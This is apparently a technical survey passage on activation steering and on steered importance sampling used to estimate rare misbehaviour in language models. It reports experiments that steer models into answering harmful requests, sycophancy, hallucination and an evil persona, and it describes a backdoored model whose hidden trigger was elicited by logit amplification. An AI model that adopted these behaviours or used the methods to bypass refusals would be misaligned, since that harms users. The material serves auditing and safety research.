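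At the smallest budgets, the informed gates had two to three times the effect of the random and entropy gates. With about half the tokens steered, the feedback gate achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. On the AlpacaEval requests, steering the same share of tokens raised perplexity only 9% as much as full steering did. But the two figures come from different prompts. Eshraghi and colleagues measured fear on continuations of neutral sentences, sampled at temperature 0.1, and did not report how fearful the AlpacaEval answers were.

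Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern when steered towards sadness. Full steering raised perplexity from 21.4 to 40.3, while steering half the tokens with the feedback gate raised it to 23.6. Neither this study nor the earlier one compared gating with constant steering at a lower coefficient. The experiments therefore show that informed gates select tokens better than chance does, but not how much they gain over lowering the coefficient.

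The emotion scores may also overstate the effect, because a classifier can give a high score to text that discusses an emotion more than it expresses it. For the prompt "Let's be friends!!", both informed gates produced a continuation that began "I'm not a big fan of the word", referring to the word "fear".

Two LLM judges compared the steered AlpacaEval answers with unsteered ones for helpfulness. With fear steering at every token, they preferred the steered answer about 39% of the time. With half the tokens steered, they preferred it 45% to 46% of the time for the feedback gate and 47% for the simpler gate, which steers the least aligned tokens. The simpler gate scored slightly higher with both judges at every budget, although its text always had higher perplexity.

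## Keeping steered activations in the range the model normally produces

Choosing which tokens to steer limits the total disturbance but does not control where each steered activation ends up. Some recent methods try to control this directly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) states the assumption behind them in general form. It assumes that natural activations concentrate in a thin region of activation space, the activation manifold, and that output becomes less reliable the further steering moves an activation from it.

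The proof that no prompt can produce a steered activation applies equally to small and large departures from the normal range, so a correction method needs a measure of how abnormal an activation is.

### How to measure abnormality

The guards in *A Coin Flip Per Token* check only an activation's length and its projection onto the steering vector. A fuller measure uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of many natural activations:

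d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation from the mean against the natural spread in its direction. In the two-number weather model, suppose that joyful texts have a mean of (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between them. The activations (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5) are both 0.5 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.5 and 1. If the joyful activations follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45, so only the first activation is unusual.

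The measure treats natural activations as a single oval cloud. If they lay on a circle, every natural point would have a distance of 1.41, while the empty centre would have a distance of 0 and count as the most normal point. Activations do sometimes lie along curves. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model's predictions towards number distributions with different means, and fits a curve through the activations for means from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between two points took the predictions far from the intended distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer.

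A generative model can learn from data which activations a language model normally produces. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion activations from web text. They suggest that a high error on an activation might indicate that it is unusual, but their experiments use the network to correct activations, not to detect unusual ones.

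To check that the network had learned the right distribution, they compared 50,000 activations that it generated with 50,000 real ones, using the Fréchet distance:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

For Llama 8B, the Fréchet distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. Activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder scored 6.91. But the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so random points from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also score about 2.60. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the finer structure that justifies using the network instead of the Mahalanobis distance.

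### The largest push that stays in range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use the Mahalanobis distance to set α separately for every token and layer:

1. Collect prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour and prompts on which it does not. Record the activations at each prompt's last token, and take the difference of means as v.
2. Reduce the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variance, because distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions.
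3. In this smaller space, calculate the mean and covariance for the prompts that show the behaviour. Set the limit ε to the distance that 95% of them fall within.
4. While the model writes, add αv with the largest α that keeps the distance at or below ε.
5. Steer only at layers where v separates the two sets of prompts well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7.

Step 4 needs no search. Let u be the activation's deviation from the mean and w the steering vector, both in the reduced space and rescaled so that the natural spread is 1 in every direction. The condition ‖u + αw‖² ≤ ε² is then quadratic in α, and its larger solution is

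α = ( −b + √(b² − 4ac) ) / 2a, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2u·w and c = ‖u‖² − ε²

If the line along v misses the region, the method uses α = −b/2a, which brings the activation as close to the region as possible. With the joyful region above and v = (0, 1), the weather model gives these values.

| Activation before steering | α | Activation after steering |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.22 | (1, 2.22) |
| (1.4, 0) | 1.71 | (1.4, 1.71) |
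| (1, 2) | 0.22 | (1, 2.22) |
| (1, 3) | −0.78 | (1, 2.22) |
| (1.6, 0) | 1.00 | (1.6, 1) |

Steering adds a little joy to an activation that already expresses it, and subtracts some from one that expresses too much. In the last row, the line misses the region, so the activation stays outside the limit even after steering.

The limit is looser than it sounds. The method always takes the largest allowed α, so every activation that can reach the region ends up on its boundary, where natural activations are rare. Each steered token passes the test, but without steering the model would very rarely produce 150 tokens in a row at the 95th percentile. The limit also doesn't constrain the directions that hold the other 60% of the variance, and it comes from the last tokens of prompts, but the method applies it to answer tokens.

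Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six instruction-tuned models. In the free-text experiments, they steered the models to invent plausible details, favour short-term rewards and answer harmful requests. The steering effect in the table is the share of answers originally lacking the behaviour that showed it after steering, as judged by GPT-4.1. A negative value means steering removed the behaviour from answers that had it. Constant steering is contrastive activation addition with a coefficient of 1. MERA is an earlier method that pushes each activation until its projection onto v reaches a fixed level.

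| Model | Effect, in-distribution | Effect, constant | Effect, MERA | Perplexity, in-distribution | Perplexity, constant | Perplexity, MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 5.96 | 5.54 | 9.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 3.63 | 2.96 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 4.88 | 4.73 | 7.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 5.73 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
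| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 3.69 | 3.20 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 4.60 | 4.13 | 11.93 |

In-Distribution Steering had the largest average effect on every model. Its perplexity was 3% to 23% higher than constant steering's. The evaluation had no separate fluency score, but the judge was instructed to count repetitive or collapsed answers to harmful requests as failures, so the effect on that task partly reflects coherence.

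MERA's poor results came mostly from the harmful requests, where its output often collapsed. One answer from Gemma 2 2B consisted largely of the word "here". The researchers had set MERA's target level using a spam detection test, so that level may have been poorly suited to the other tasks.

Constant steering did well on harmful requests but badly elsewhere, which suggests that In-Distribution Steering helps mainly by finding a suitable strength for each behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, In-Distribution Steering's average α was 0.12 for harmful requests and 0.33 for short-term rewards. Constant steering at 1.5 is a useful comparison because its strength, averaged over all layers, is about the same on harmful requests.

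| Harmful requests, Gemma 2 2B | Average α | Effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.12 | 0.92 | 7.85 |
| Constant, coefficient 1.5 | about 0.12 | 0.69 | 8.15 |
| Constant, coefficient 1 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 6.86 |

Adapting the steering strength to each token works better than holding it constant at the same average. A lower constant strength works better still, but a researcher would have to find it by trial and error for each behaviour.

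The researchers also varied ε on Gemma 2 2B across five datasets. Loosening the limit made the steering effect slightly stronger, so staying in range does weaken steering, but the loss appears to be small near the chosen threshold. They did not report how the looser limit affected perplexity.

### Removing the abnormal part with a diffusion model

In-Distribution Steering can only reduce the steering strength. Luo and colleagues instead let steering move the activation outside the normal range, then correct it with a diffusion model they call a Generative Latent Prior.

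It learns from natural activations mixed with random noise. With z₀ as the activation, each number rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and e as the noise, the mixture is

z = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · e

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network sees z and t and learns to predict e − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving in the opposite direction in small steps removes the noise.

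The correction borrows a technique from image editing:

1. Add αv to the activation as usual.
2. Mix the result with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5).
3. Remove the noise over a schedule of 20 time points, from t = 0.5 to t = 0.
4. Pass the cleaned activation to the next layer.

The noise hides fine detail, and the network fills in what natural activations usually contain. Strong features should remain, ideally including the steered concept.

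How much of the push survives can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose that natural activations have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in some direction, and that the network is perfect. A push in that direction then shrinks on average to this fraction of its size:

(1 − t)σ / √( (1 − t)²σ² + t² )

| Natural spread σ in the direction of the push | Push kept at t = 0.2 | Push kept at t = 0.5 |
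|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |

The correction removes most of a push in directions where natural activations barely vary and keeps most of it where they vary a lot. This works as intended if the damage lies in the low-variance directions and the concept in the high-variance ones. But if the target behaviour is so rare that natural activations hardly ever move towards it, the correction would cancel the steering along with the damage. Real activations do not follow a normal distribution, so the percentages are only a guide.

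The same fraction applies to the activation's information about the current sentence, so the correction also damages text that needs no repair. Luo and colleagues measured this damage by noising and denoising unsteered activations. The language model's loss rose by 0.05 on the base version of Llama 8B and by 0.09 on the instruction-tuned version, or about 5% and 9% in perplexity. Using a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions instead raised the loss by 0.20 and 0.22. They suggest that giving the denoising network the original activation as well as the noisy one could preserve more information.

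To see whether the correction was worthwhile, they plotted concept score against fluency over a range of coefficients, with and without it. This is a sound way to check for a lost steering signal. If the correction merely weakened the push, the two curves would coincide, because lowering α would have the same result. The corrected curve was better in all three settings:

- 500 sparse-autoencoder features on the base model, with five instructions each
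- three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) on the instruction-tuned model, with 200 answers each
- positive and negative sentiment on the base model, with 1,000 sentence openings.

LLM judges scored the first two settings. For sentiment, a classifier scored the concept, and the language model's own average negative log-probability measured fluency. In a separate sentiment test on Llama 1B, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation.

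Individual points on the curves show how much more strongly one can steer at the same fluency. The sentiment and feature coefficients below are multiples of the average activation length.

| Setting | Coefficient without correction | Coefficient with correction | Fluency without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 (of 100) |
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
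| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 (of 2) |

With the evil persona, the correction allowed a 50% longer steering push. The answers were clearly more menacing, but a fluency of 34 out of 100 is poor with or without the correction, and one corrected answer still contained phrases such as "endless drudg madness". In the sentiment setting, uncorrected steering turned one opening into a loop about having been a very good student, while the corrected version produced a normal sentence about a childhood story. The researchers chose these examples at high coefficients, where there is the most damage to correct.

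### Learning the whole path

The correction above leaves the steering vector as it is and cleans up afterwards. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, drop the fixed vector. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network that reads the current activation and a written description of the concept, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", and predicts which way to move. It then takes several steps:

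hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · f(hₖ, kT/N, concept)

Here f is the network, N is the number of steps (normally three) and T sets the overall strength. If f always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with α = T.

Training adjusts the network so that the steered language model gives a high probability to texts that express a concept, with T drawn at random between 0.5 and 2. A second loss term penalises the network for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts. Nothing in the training rewards keeping activations in their normal range. FLAS optimises the text directly, so it partly tests whether activations need to be kept in that range.

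Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts for two Gemma 2 models and tested it on 100 others, using the AxBench benchmark. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS, new concepts | 1.015 | 1.113 |
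| Prompting, new concepts | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| FLAS, training concepts | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Difference-of-means vector, training concepts | 0.178 | 0.322 |

FLAS does much better than a fixed vector, even though it used T = 2 throughout while the benchmark tuned the vector's strength for each concept. It also clearly beats prompting on the smaller model. On the larger model, its lead over prompting is only 0.022, less than the margin of about 0.04 that the researchers estimated on the smaller model for a random choice of 100 concepts.

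The network moves activations along a bent path. With ten steps, the early moves pointed in quite different directions from the late ones (a cosine similarity below 0.25), while the late moves roughly agreed with each other (above 0.7). The direction of the total movement also differed between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.29. A version trained to take a single step scored 0.837 instead of 1.015. These results are good evidence that a single fixed vector is a poor way to express many concepts. They do not show that the path follows a curved manifold, since a flexible network could learn a bent path for other reasons.

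Training on the text did not keep the output fluent at every steering strength. At T = 4, twice the highest value used in training, average fluency on the smaller model was about 0.85. This is not as low as it seems, because the judge gave the unsteered answers in three published examples a fluency score of only 1. But without the term that separates the concepts, fluency at T = 4 fell to about 0.2. Jin and colleagues think this term keeps the network from using the same direction for every concept.

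### A model that filters its own activations

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, build the filter into the language model. In each layer of a transformer, the attention step is followed by a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. Their ParityTransformer places a bottleneck before every feedforward step:

1. Compare the activation with a very large, fixed collection of directions, or features.
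2. Keep the few with the strongest scores (48 in total) and discard the rest.
3. Rebuild the activation from these features and restore its original length.
4. Give only the rebuilt version to the feedforward step.

The name comes from how the model generates the features. It computes each number in a feature from whether a certain count of bits is odd or even, so it doesn't have to store the features in memory. Any two features are almost at right angles.

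A steering vector usually adds small stray components along with the intended one. Stray components outside the top 48 never reach the feedforward step, and Mack and colleagues see this as a natural defence against loss of fluency. They steered the 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer and a standard transformer with similar predictive accuracy, and had an LLM judge score the output for concept and fluency. The ParityTransformer's concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for the standard model, and its fluency declined more gradually as the steering got stronger.

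The experiment does not isolate the filter's effect. The researchers steered the ParityTransformer at many layers with small coefficients (2 to 10) and the standard model at one layer with large ones (20 to 75), because they found that each setup worked best for its model. The steering vectors also came from different sources: the ParityTransformer's built-in features and, for the standard model, a sparse autoencoder. The experiment therefore compares the best available way of steering each model. Both peaks are low, and any of these differences could account for the gap of 0.05.

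The filter's design also suggests that it gives only partial protection. It keeps the 48 strongest features whether or not they are normal, so a large push gets through. A push that takes up several of the 48 places may displace features that describe the prompt, and one too weak to enter the top 48 has no effect on that feedforward step. The attention steps still read the unfiltered residual stream. The feedforward step always receives a combination of 48 known features, but that combination may be one that no text produces.

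### What the methods cost to train

| Method | What is trained | Training cost | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | Nothing | Means, covariances and principal components from one set of example prompts per behaviour | A short calculation per token and steered layer |
| Generative Latent Prior | A network with 3.4 billion parameters for Llama 8B | 1 billion activations; the longest run took 5.6 days on one A100 graphics processor | 19 runs of the network per steered token |
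| FLAS | A network with 98 million parameters (Gemma 2 2B) or 255 million (9B) | At most 80,000 steps of 32 short texts | Generation takes 1.52 times as long (2B) or 1.39 times (9B) |
| ParityTransformer | The whole language model | 8 to 14 times that of a standard model of similar ability | A bottleneck in every layer |

Running the diffusion model's 3.4 billion parameters 19 times takes roughly eight times as much arithmetic as running Llama 8B once, so corrected steering could be far slower than the unsteered model unless the researcher corrects only a few tokens. Improving the diffusion model also takes a lot of computation, about 60 times as much for each halving of the gap between its error and the estimated minimum.

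The diffusion model and FLAS can each be used for many behaviours once trained, but only with one language model. In-Distribution Steering needs new example prompts for every behaviour. The ParityTransformer cannot be applied to existing models, because its bottleneck has to be there from the start of training.

### Can a normal activation still produce bad text?

Steering can make text less fluent even when it keeps activations in the normal range, because an activation may be normal in general but wrong for its place in the text. If the activation that a model produces at the end of a cheerful film review is put at the end of a question about tax, the next word will probably suit the review. The activation should still score as normal on any measure, since a real prompt produced it. In the weather model, In-Distribution Steering moves the activation to (1, 2.22), which is within the range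 for joyful texts, but the probability of "joy" after "The weather today is" rises from 0.1% to 8.8%.

Both Vogels and colleagues' limit and Luo and colleagues' diffusion model adjust each activation without using the prompt or the neighbouring tokens, so the corrected text can be fluent without answering the prompt. When Luo and colleagues asked the model to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and dates, the corrected output was a readable story about a man who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983, and it never solved the problem. The judge in that experiment scored only concept and fluency, so it did not penalise the failure to follow the instruction.

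Once a steered answer starts repeating itself, its activations may still fall within the normal range, for the same reason. The unsteered model produces similar activations when it reads repetitive text, and web text contains plenty of lists and boilerplate.

Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B to improve its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With In-Distribution Steering, the model missed 49% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, while constant steering at a coefficient of 1 slightly improved its accuracy. Limiting activations this way kept them near those of questions the model answers correctly, but evidently did not supply the knowledge needed for each question.

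Fluent output doesn't always require normal activations, since Mishra and colleagues got fluent answers from activations that no prompt can produce. The best evidence that closeness to the normal range matters comes from Luo and colleagues' experiments with diffusion models of different sizes on Llama 1B. The better a diffusion model had learned the distribution of natural activations, the more it improved the combined concept and fluency score. But a better diffusion model also preserves more of the original activation, which would help even if abnormality were harmless. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing two pushes with the same length and steering effect, one that stays within the normal range and one that leaves it.

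## Steered sampling for finding and estimating rare behaviours

Steering can produce a fluent answer that the unsteered model would almost never give. This hardly matters for a change of style, but it does when researchers use steering to study rare misconduct. To find one example of a behaviour, they only need text readable enough for them to recognise it. Estimating how often the unsteered model shows the behaviour also requires each text's probability under both models, and the estimate is unreliable if the steered model rarely writes the texts in which the unsteered model usually shows it.

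In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary tests can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. Few researchers can sample that often, but a service with a million queries a day would produce a one-in-a-million behaviour about once a day.

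### Finding an example

Training can give a model an unwanted behaviour that is too rare for normal testing to reveal. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) brings out such behaviour by exaggerating whatever the training changed. Researchers now call the method logit difference amplification. It runs the model from before the training and the model from after it on the same text, then combines their logits:

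amplified logits = after + α · (after − before)

The decoder samples a token from the amplified logits, appends it to both contexts and repeats. The method needs no steering vector, and the researcher doesn't have to know which behaviour to look for. If p is the distribution after training and p₀ the one before it, the decoder samples from

q(x) = p(x) · ( p(x) / p₀(x) )^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dong and colleagues' method for amplifying a system prompt has the same form, with two prompts in place of two stages of training.

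The right amplification factor α depends on how much training changed the logits. If training doubled a token's probability, then before division by Z, α = 0.3 multiplies it by another 1.2 and α = 20 by about a million. If training raised the probability by only 2%, α = 20 multiplies it by about 1.5. Goodfire used very different values in its three experiments.

| Experiment | α | Normal sampling | Amplified sampling |
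|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Model with a hidden trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

The first row gives the share of harmful answers to a non-medical question about an unhappy marriage. In the second row, training had taught the model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and amplification made it produce the phrase without the trigger. The third row concerns a harmful request that the model refused in every normal sample at that point in training. By the end of the training stage it complied once in 100 samples, so amplification gave an early warning.

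A high α makes the answers less coherent. An α of 20 worked for OLMo because the two sets of logits were still close after 5% of training, and Goodfire advises a lower value later in training. Goodfire describes the amplified answers to the marriage question as coherent and prints a random selection of them, but it doesn't report coherence scores, so the experiments don't show how quickly the text deteriorates as α rises.

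Goodfire also warns that the method detects unwanted behaviour but does not measure how common it is. In the medical experiment, the amplified rate was about 330 times the true one, and that factor can't be worked out from the amplified answers alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on the method, according to the references in *Diff Mining* (2026).

A researcher who has found an example can calculate its probability under the unsteered model. The behaviour must be at least that common, but this minimum is usually too low to be useful. A 50-token answer with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴, because it is one of a huge number of possible wordings of the behaviour. The behaviour's frequency is the sum of the probabilities of all these wordings.

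### Estimating a rate from steered samples

Importance sampling estimates this total from a limited number of steered texts. Let f(y) be 1 if the text y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let R be the rate at which the unsteered model shows it.

1. By definition, R = Σ p(y) · f(y), where the sum runs over all possible texts.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) gives R = Σ q(y) · [ p(y)/q(y) ] · f(y).
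3. This is the average value of w(y) · f(y) over texts from the steered model, where w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight.
4. With n steered texts, the estimate is therefore (1/n) · Σ w(yᵢ) · f(yᵢ).

A text's weight is the product of p/q over all its tokens, computed by running both models over the text. The estimate is correct on average if the steered model can produce every text that shows the behaviour and that the unsteered model can produce.

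In the concert example, the unsteered model gives "sublime" a probability of 1%, and steering at α = 2 raises it to 52%. In 100 unsteered samples, the word appears once on average, and often not at all. With steering, it appears about 52 times, and each occurrence gets a weight of 0.01/0.52, or about 0.019. The estimate of the unsteered probability is therefore close to 52 × 0.019 / 100 = 0.01, with a typical error of about 10%. Unsteered sampling would need over 10,000 samples to be as precise.

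### Stronger steering can make the estimate worse

Steering works well for "sublime" because the vector promotes that word most. Strong steering works less well for estimating the total probability of enthusiastic words, which is 15%, because two-thirds of that total belongs to "great", which becomes less likely. The last column shows how many steered samples are needed to estimate the total as precisely as one unsteered sample does.

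| α | Enthusiastic words among the samples | Samples needed, compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 1 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 99% | 3.8 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 25 |

At α = 4, almost every sample shows the target behaviour, but the estimate is much less precise than one from ordinary sampling. The steered model writes "great" only 0.3% of the time, so each occurrence has a weight of 32. About 73% of batches of 100 samples would not include the word. Those batches would give estimates close to 5%, a third of the true rate, while a batch with one "great" would give an estimate of about 37%. The method is correct on average, but a single batch usually gives an underestimate.

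In the worst case, importance sampling finds no input that produces the rare event and estimates its probability as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in small transformers, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest of them. The inputs were random and the model always chose its top token, so the samplers had to search for inputs instead of answers.

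Parulekar and Liu argue that scores for such estimates should reflect the consequences of each kind of error, since an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate can waste auditing effort. One existing measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they developed an adjustable version that stays finite.

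The ideal sampler would produce only texts that show the behaviour, and would keep their relative probabilities under p. Every weight would then equal R, so one sample would be enough to estimate R exactly. Normally nobody can build this sampler, but it is the target for steering.

### Why implausible text gets almost no weight

Importance weights multiply across tokens, so a few implausible tokens can make an answer's weight negligible. Suppose two steered answers both show the behaviour. In the plausible one, steering raised the probability of three tokens from 5% to 50% and left the others unchanged. In the implausible one, steering did the same to those three tokens and also raised ten others from 0.1% to 50%.

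| Answer | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.1³ | 10⁻³ |
| Implausible | 0.1³ × 0.002¹⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ |

If a batch of 1,000 steered texts contains 100 answers of the plausible kind and 600 of the implausible kind, the estimated rate is 100 × 10⁻³ / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The 600 implausible answers add a negligible amount to the estimate, but the researcher still has to generate and judge them. If the whole batch were implausible, the estimate would be practically zero, even if the unsteered model often shows the behaviour using different wording.

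Unlike perplexity, the weight does not improve with repetition. In the weather example at α = 2, five uses of "joy" in a row have a weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and further repetition only lowers it, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is because the weight is a product, which keeps the full penalty for the unlikely beginning, while an average dilutes it.

The average of −ln w over texts sampled from q is the KL divergence KL(q‖p) for the whole text. If steering causes a divergence of 0.3 nats per token, a typical 200-token answer has a weight of around e⁻⁶⁰, or 10⁻²⁶. A vector that works well for chatting may therefore be useless for sampling unless something limits its effect on the whole answer.

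### Mixing, switching and the search for settings

Angell and colleagues used two ways to bring the steered sampler closer to the unsteered model. One is to mix the two distributions linearly at every token:

q′(x) = (1 − m) · q(x) + m · p(x)

Here m is the unsteered model's share. With m = 0.1, every token remains at least a tenth as likely as it is under p, so sampling can still produce texts that steering had made very improbable. In the concert example at α = 4, this reduces the number of samples needed from 25 times the unsteered number to about 6 times. It improves fluency only slightly, because a bad token that steering promotes keeps at least 90% of its steered probability.

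With m = 0.1, one token can raise a text's weight at most tenfold, but over 100 tokens those factors could multiply to 10¹⁰⁰. Mixing whole texts gives a much tighter limit. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out the general formula for such mixtures. If the decoder uses p for a randomly chosen share m of the texts and q for the others, the weight is

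w(y) = p(y) / ( (1 − m) · q(y) + m · p(y) )

which cannot exceed 1/m, or 10 in this case, however long the text is.

The other method in Angell and colleagues' sampler is switching, in which the steered model generates the first t tokens and the unsteered model generates the rest. Both distributions assign the same probabilities to tokens after the switch, so those tokens don't change the weight. At 0.3 nats per token, switching after 20 tokens gives a typical weight of e⁻⁶, about 0.002, instead of 10⁻²⁶. Switching suits behaviours that depend mainly on how an answer begins. The unsteered model has to process the prompt and the opening again for the weights to be correct, because if it reuses activations stored during steering, its predictions after the switch are not those of p.

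The sampler has three settings: the steering strength, the share m and the switching point t. Angell and colleagues chose them by the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate a pilot batch, with a random combination of settings for each text.
2. Have a judge mark the texts that show the behaviour, and calculate their importance weights.
3. For each combination in a grid, calculate −(1/k) · Σ w(yᵢ) · f(yᵢ) · ln q(yᵢ), where k is the number of pilot texts and q is the sampler with those settings.
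4. Choose the combination with the lowest score.

Up to a constant and a scaling factor, this score estimates the KL divergence from the ideal sampler to the sampler being tested. A combination scores well if it gives high probability to texts that show the behaviour and are plausible under p. Implausible pilot texts have almost no influence because their weights are small. In the concert example, the exact scores for α = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.41, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.47, so the search would choose α = 1, which also needs the fewest samples.

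Step 3 reuses the existing texts, with one run over them for each combination. Its weakness is that any form of the behaviour missing from the pilot batch cannot affect the choice.

Dorman and colleagues sample whole texts from p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)) instead of using steering vectors. Here φ(y) is a measurement of the text, such as its reading difficulty, and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours unusual values. This distribution has the same form as the best distribution under a KL penalty. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that makes the samples follow the target distribution in the long run. Because the method can require a very large number of generated texts, they demonstrated it on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories.

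### Testing the estimates on sycophancy and invented facts

Angell and colleagues applied their sampler to sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 leading questions for each trait. One sycophancy question states the opinion that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asks the model to agree. One hallucination question is about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist.

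They generated answers with a system prompt that encouraged the trait and with a standard one, used a judge to filter both sets, and built difference-of-means vectors from the answers that remained. For these traits, they used the cross-entropy search to choose the layer as well as the other settings.

The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted as sycophantic or hallucinating only if it scored at least 50 on both. Incoherent text therefore contributes nothing to the estimate, even if its importance weight is large.

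The researchers compared the results with direct counts from 10,000 unsteered answers per question. At every sample size, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling. It helped more with sycophancy than with hallucination, because sycophancy was much rarer on these questions and ordinary sampling already works well for common behaviour.

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 unsteered ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. In all five models, the settings from the search gave a smaller error than any of the fixed steering strengths they tried.

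The direct counts are too imprecise to test the smallest estimates. Ten harmful answers among 10,000 indicate a rate of one in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 answers will be harmful. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero from this comparison. The results are therefore good evidence for rates above about one in 10,000, but they cannot confirm estimates as small as the method's five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

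An accurate rate for one question may also say little about similar questions. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of 309 StrongREJECT requests. The estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude, although the meaning was generally the same. They then used the estimates to predict how likely a new set of n questions is to include at least one with a rate above some threshold:

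1 − (share of tested questions at or below the threshold)ⁿ

If 1% of tested questions exceed the threshold, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings predicted the results on the other 70% well. Such estimates work when the new questions come from the same source as the tested ones, but real users' questions may not.

### Why floors and estimates conflict

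A token-probability floor makes steered text more plausible, but it also prevents the sampler from producing some texts. Importance sampling cannot correct for this because it only reweights texts that were sampled. The estimate therefore converges to the rate of the behaviour in texts that satisfy the floor, and taking more samples reduces its variance without removing this bias.

The loss can be large. A floor that removes 1% of the unsteered probability at each step rules out 63% of ordinary 100-token texts. If answers with the target behaviour are ruled out equally often, the estimate will be 37% of the true rate. The underestimate may be worse for rare behaviours, because they often begin with an unlikely token. For example, if a sycophantic answer always opens with "Absolutely", which has a probability of 0.2% under p, a floor of ε = 0.01 removes this opening and the estimated rate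 is zero.

The average weight of all the samples, including those without the behaviour, can reveal the problem. It estimates how much of the unsteered distribution the sampler can reach. It should be close to 1, but with the floor in the 63% example it tends towards 0.37. An average well below 1 can also occur by chance when a few texts carry most of the weight, so it suggests the problem but doesn't confirm it.

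Mixing with p removes the conflict. If q is the distribution after the floor and m is 0.1, a token below the floor keeps a tenth of its unsteered probability instead of none. In the 63% example, about 10% of 100-token samples would then contain at least one such token. Each of these tokens multiplies the text's weight by 10 to make up for its lower frequency. The decoder must apply the floor before mixing, because applying it afterwards would delete these tokens again.

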